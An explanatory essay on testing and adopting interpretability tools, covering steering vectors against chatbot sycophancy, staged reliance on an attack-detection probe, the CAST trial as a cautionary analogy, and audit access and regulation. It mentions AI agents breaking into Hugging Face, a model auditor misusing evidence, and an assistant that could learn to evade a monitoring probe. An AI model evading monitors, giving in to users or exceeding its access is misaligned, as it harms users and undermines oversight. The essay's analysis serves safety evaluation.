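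One group of engineers gets three days to tune the vector, and another gets three days to write the prompt. Both groups work on conversations kept out of the test. Nineteen random vectors of the same length barely change the chatbot's behaviour, so the real vector passes that control. Clinicians then judge the test conversations without knowing which version produced them.

| Share of conversations | Unchanged | System prompt | Steering vector |
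|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in, standard English (1,000) | 30% | 9% | 7% |
| Gives in, slang or Spanish (500) | 30% | 10% | 19% |
| Wrongly holds firm (500) | 6% | 8% | 21% |
| Gives in to persistent expert testers (200) | 70% | 35% | 22% |

If the team had stopped after the first row, it would probably have chosen the vector, although a difference of 2 points in 1,000 conversations could easily be chance. Of the 300 English conversations in which the unchanged chatbot gave in, the vector fixed 250 and the prompt fixed 215. But the vector also caused 20 new failures, compared with 5 for the prompt.

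The vector fails all three conditions. With the vector, the chatbot gives in too often in slang and Spanish, and it becomes much more stubborn. The vector also does worse than the prompt on both measures. The prompt meets the first two conditions.

The team also wants to know how much the difference matters. It expects the chatbot to be right in 8,000 of every 10,000 disputes, with 70 per cent of them in standard English.

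- With the vector, the chatbot gives in wrongly 5,600 × 0.07 + 2,400 × 0.19 = 848 times and wrongly holds firm 2,000 × 0.21 = 420 times, for 1,268 errors.
- With the prompt, the figures are 744 and 160, for 904 errors.
- With no change, they are 2,400 and 120, for 2,520 errors.

The vector halves the number of errors, so a trial without the prompt would have made it look like a clear success.

The best argument for the vector is in the last row of the table, which shows that persistent testers overcame the prompt more often than the vector. If some patients argue as skilfully as the testers, the gap between the two methods narrows. But the vector makes fewer errors overall only if such patients account for at least about a third of the disputes in which the chatbot is right, and the company's records suggest they account for a few per cent.

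A company that handled only standard English might decide differently. With the vector, the model would give in 560 times and wrongly hold firm 420 times. With the prompt, it would give in 720 times and wrongly hold firm 160 times. The vector would be the better choice if giving in did more than about 1.6 times as much harm as wrongly holding firm, provided that the vector's 2-point advantage was real. The company would have to collect more conversations to check whether it was.

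This company adopts the prompt. The prompted chatbot held firm in all 300 of the test's disputes about possible heart attacks and strokes. By the rule of three, it could give in up to 1 per cent of the time, which is too often for an emergency. The company therefore keeps its existing software rule, which displays the emergency number whenever a patient mentions symptoms of either, whatever the chatbot writes.

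The engineers now want to add the vector to the prompt at half strength. This might make the chatbot harder to wear down without making it so stubborn. But this is a new method that they thought of after seeing these results, so they need to write down new conditions and test it on conversations they haven't used.

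## Staged adoption, disclosure and independent checks

Even thorough testing leaves gaps, but a company can control how much depends on the method and let other people check the evidence.

### Four stages of reliance

Suppose a company already has a text filter that detects users asking its assistant for help with cyberattacks, and has built a probe for the same purpose. The company can increase its reliance on the probe in stages.

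| Stage | What happens when the probe fires | Evidence needed to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen | The score goes into a log and nobody acts on it | The probe passed its tests on stored data |
| Advisory | A reviewer sees the flag and reads the conversation | Reviewers can cope with the number of false alarms on live traffic |
| One layer | The software blocks the request, and the filter keeps running | The probe catches attacks that the filter misses |
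| Alone | The software blocks the request, and there is no filter | The probe missed almost none of several thousand independent attacks, including some by skilled testers |

Running the probe in the background takes few resources and lets staff log how often it fires on real users and where it disagrees with the filter. They can then read a sample of the disagreements to see whether the probe or the filter was right.

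At the advisory stage, the company has to test its reviewers as well as the probe, since people often follow wrong advice. It can mix some known attacks into the conversations, hide the probe's flag on a random half, and compare how accurate the reviewers are with and without the flag.

The probe is a useful second layer only if it catches attacks that the filter misses. Suppose the filter misses 200 of 1,000 attacks and the probe misses 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 20 attacks will get past both. If both are weak against attacks disguised as homework, 80 might get through. The probe catches 90 per cent of attacks in both cases, so the company can't judge the extra protection from that rate alone and has to count the attacks that both miss.

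A method can stay at the third stage indefinitely. Companies would move to the fourth mainly to save the cost of the other safeguards, and they can reach it without noticing. In Google's combined system for Gemini, for example, the language model classified only the prompts for which the probe's score was inconclusive. An attack that gets a very low score from the probe therefore never reaches the language model, even though an engineer might describe the system as having two layers.

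Before launch, the company should write down what would make it withdraw the probe, because budgets and customers will later depend on the probe staying in use. For example, staff could slip 100 new artificial attacks into the traffic each week and withdraw the probe if it misses 11 or more. A probe that still catches 95 per cent of such attacks would fail this check by chance about once in 87 weeks. A probe that had declined to 80 per cent would have a more than 99 per cent chance of failing in any given week. The check covers only the kinds of attack that staff think of, so they should also watch for sudden changes in how often the probe fires.

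The company can withdraw the probe only if it has something to fall back on. If it has let the filter go out of date or moved the reviewers to other work, it will probably keep using a failing probe. Sending a random 5 per cent of traffic through the old arrangement keeps that arrangement working and lets the company keep comparing it with the probe. One named person should be able to switch the probe off without the product team's agreement. When the company updates the assistant, the probe should go back to running unseen.

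### The CAST trial

Doctors once widely prescribed heart drugs because they improved the wrong measure. After a heart attack, many patients have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats can turn into a fatal rhythm, so suppressing them seemed likely to save lives. The drugs encainide and flecainide did suppress them. The number of extra beats was a *surrogate measure*, something easy to observe that stands in for the outcome that matters.

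According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a case report and literature review, US regulators approved flecainide in 1985 for a more serious rhythm disorder. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing the extra beats prevented sudden death. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that researchers randomly assigned 755 patients to one of the two drugs and 743 to a placebo. They stopped this part of the trial early, after an average of ten months, because patients on the drugs had 3.6 times the risk of dying from a disturbed heart rhythm (95 per cent confidence interval 1.7 to 7.9) and 2.5 times the risk of dying from any cause (1.6 to 4.5).

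The drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, as the theory predicted, but more patients died. Similarly, a steering vector may lower a chatbot's sycophancy score but leave users worse off, and nobody will know without measuring how it affects them.

The comparison with CAST is imperfect because its researchers could count deaths, whereas a developer has no reliable record of the deception that a monitor missed. Attackers also adapt to evade a monitor, a problem that heart drug trials don't have. Testing is easier for companies than for doctors in other ways, because companies can assign conversations at random, get many results within days and switch a method off at once. Interpretability hasn't caused any documented harm on the scale of the harm from the heart drugs.

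The trial's history also shows the risk of too much caution. Doctors later applied its result to patients it hadn't studied, such as those with thickened heart muscle or stable coronary disease. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* adds that the restrictions moved patients to other drugs with their own toxic effects. Interpretability researchers could make a similar mistake by treating SAEs' poor results at detecting known concepts as a reason not to use them to suggest new ones.

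Philosophers disagree about the lesson of CAST. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* recounts the usual reading, which is that trials are better evidence than plausible mechanisms. Bennett Holman argues instead that the drug industry's sponsorship caused massive bias in this case, so it can't settle which kind of evidence is better in general. On either reading, doctors needed to know both what the evidence measured and who had paid for it.

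### Stating what was tested

Joshi and colleagues offer researchers a seven-item checklist for matching a claim to its evidence. The company's engineers might fill it in like this.

| Item | Entry for the probe |
|---|---|
| What was measured | Share of test attacks that the probe flags at the chosen threshold |
| Level of the evidence | Association |
| Level the claim needs | Association, since the claim is only that the probe detects attacks |
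| Is the evidence at least as high as the claim? | Yes |
| Alternatives not ruled out | The probe may respond to security vocabulary rather than harmful intent |
| What was varied | Prompt length, language, random seed |
| Where the claim applies, and not beyond | Users' messages to this version of the assistant, and not the assistant's replies |

If the answer to the fourth item is no, the researchers should run a stronger experiment or choose a weaker verb. The last item is the most useful to a buyer because it rules out particular uses.

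The checklist has no item for a baseline, so a researcher could fill in all seven items honestly and still overstate a comparison with language models. Joshi and colleagues praise Google's paper on the Gemini probes for wording that fits its method throughout. That praise is fair for the paper's causal claims, but the paper overstates its comparison with language models in places.

Lin and Liu want researchers who make a causal claim to say so in the abstract and name the strategy that supports it. The researchers would also list their assumptions in a numbered section, with their reasons for believing each one. For every core assumption, they would provide a test, an analysis of what happens if the assumption fails, or a statement of what finding would count against it.

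Lin and Liu apply this to a well-known study of how GPT-2 small identifies which of two people receives something. Its researchers would have had to state, for example, their assumption that their patches didn't activate a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Other researchers raised that problem a year later. If the assumption had been stated, a reviewer could have raised it before publication. Lin and Liu took the idea from econometrics, where stating assumptions has given critics something definite to examine, though it hasn't ended disputes. They accept that assumption sections could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for assumptions that could turn out false.

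Both proposals date from 2026, and neither team tested whether its form leads researchers to write more careful papers or helps readers make better decisions. The closest evidence is the randomised trial of health press releases, in which press officers often undid edits that had made the claims more accurate. A voluntary form may therefore change little unless conferences or customers require it.

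When a search finds nothing, the developer should state what it covered. Instead of "the model has no deception circuit", a developer could write "we found none in the layers we examined, using tools that detected 60 per cent of the circuits we planted". Developers can also estimate coverage by taking concepts the model clearly knows and counting how many have a matching feature, as researchers did with the London boroughs and Claude 3 Sonnet's SAE features. Anyone relying on those features to rule out dangerous knowledge should be told how many boroughs had no matching feature.

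Some evaluators already disclose the conditions they worked under. METR (2026) opened its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note explaining that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text. It also listed the versions of the model it had received. Readers therefore know that OpenAI could have changed the text, though not whether it did. Companies announcing results should state the limits of those results just as prominently.

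### Replication and access

Outside researchers can catch errors that no disclosure form would reveal. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory accounts of how a network performs a type of mathematical operation. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for the results to be compared. Repeating either experiment exactly would probably have confirmed its result, so replication is more informative when the second team also varies the method.

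Lan and colleagues propose a public site for replications, failed experiments and criticism that would link each claim to the results it depends on. If one of those results proved wrong, everyone following the claim would get a warning. The site has no user community yet. Six of the seven authors are affiliated with the AI company Martian. The authors sensibly advise against trusting any auditing guidelines developed through the site until someone has tested them in practice.

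Replicating work on a commercial model requires access to it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send queries and see the outputs. White-box access can include the weights and activations, and outside-the-box access can include code, documents and the company's own test results.

More access doesn't always improve an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small networks as auditors, varying how much of the target model each auditor could read, how many queries it could make and the auditor's own size.

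- When the auditor estimated how differently a classifier treated two groups, extra queries and a larger auditor helped more than extra access.
- When it had to detect that a developer had swapped in the model's response to a different input, access was decisive.
- When it had to detect lies by four large language models, only the first hidden layer it could read was crucial. On kinds of lie missing from its training, more access didn't always help, but a larger auditor did.

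A company that won't reveal its model's activations could therefore make up for it by allowing the auditor more queries in a fairness audit, but probably not in an audit for manipulation. The simulated auditors learned from examples with known answers, which a real auditor may not have.

An auditor can also misuse the evidence it gets. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small language model write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. For some reports, the model could use SAE labels and other readings from a second model's internals. These reports cited about ten pieces of evidence each, compared with four for reports based on ordinary notes, but reviewers judged them less well grounded in the passage (3.25 against 4.52 out of 5).

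Yoo then supplied internal evidence that belonged to a different passage. The reports still cited nearly ten pieces of it each. Reviewers judged that 39 of the 60 reports were largely correct about the policy but seriously misused evidence, and only 3 of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The passage itself contained the answer, and a stronger auditor might have noticed the mismatch. Even so, anyone commissioning an audit could run the same kind of check by slipping in some evidence from another model and seeing whether the auditor objects.

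Outside evaluators have had much less access than the simulated auditors. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could address only seven agreed questions, couldn't query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report.

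The assessments OpenAI announced in November give outsiders more time, but OpenAI keeps considerable control. Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months, although OpenAI can withhold information on security or intellectual-property grounds and will choose which staff Apollo may interview. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that Goodfire's promised "deep access" is undefined. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

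Control over publication is also in dispute. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, citing two people familiar with the talks. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Companies have trade secrets to protect, but an evaluator's findings about a model's internals will often contain some.

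### What the rules require

Current rules deal more with whether outsiders examine a developer than with what counts as good evidence about a model's internals. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues say the definition is so narrow that the Hugging Face break-in didn't qualify. In Illinois, SB 315 will require developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The voluntary White House Accord includes a pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Neither these provisions nor the right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act set a standard for probes, SAE features or steering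 results. Developers' own safety documents, such as Anthropic's system cards, mostly treat such results as supporting evidence.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes graded assurance levels that would show readers what they must assume to trust an audit. Regulators could apply the same idea to evidence about model internals without prescribing a method, since prescribing one would risk locking in a method that later fails. Whenever a developer relies on a finding about internals in a safety argument, a regulator could require the developer to state how much of the model it searched, report how a simpler method performed, and let an auditor rerun the analysis on models with planted faults. The regulator could also ask what the developer would have done without the finding. If the developer would have done the same thing, the evidence matters less and the audit can be lighter.

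### The cost of waiting

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Hadas Orgad and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that the field has had too little practical effect. Conferences accept new methods that have no demonstrated use, and reviewers may dismiss a working application as mere engineering. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8 per cent of submissions were flagged by at least one reviewer as not actionable enough. Other researchers mostly cite interpretability papers for their concepts, not because the findings changed how they build models. People outside the field often lack the skills to use the methods, and most methods need access to weights that leading companies keep private.

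Orgad and colleagues also think that interpretability can do things other methods can't. Hallucinations and biases persist as models grow, and ordinary tests reveal these faults without explaining them. A targeted repair could cost much less than retraining. They argue that nobody can fully establish that a model's goals match human ones without looking inside it. They also argue that cheaper monitoring could let regulators avoid blunt measures such as pausing deployment. Waiting to use interpretability methods would also deprive the field of feedback from real use.

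The argument for adopting a method quickly is strongest where existing safeguards are weak. Suppose a company's filter misses 20 attacks a month and a probe would catch half of those. Delaying the probe by six months would let through 60 attacks that it would have stopped. If the filter missed only one attack a month, the same delay would let through three.

However, Orgad and colleagues still want tests to show that a method beats prompting and fine-tuning, works in realistic settings and leaves the model's other abilities intact. Many SAE and steering methods have failed at least one of these tests. Orgad and colleagues also acknowledge that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is "largely unsolved". Their own examples show how hard it is to judge when a method is ready. They list model editing among the well-validated uses, although edited models did much worse once researchers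 let them answer freely.

The first company should probably start using its probe early, as long as the filter stays on, users can appeal wrongly blocked requests, and staff plant attacks to check that the probe still works. It would immediately get some protection and evidence that it couldn't get from stored data. The same reasoning wouldn't justify training the assistant against the probe, because the assistant might learn to evade it, and the company would then lose its means of noticing.
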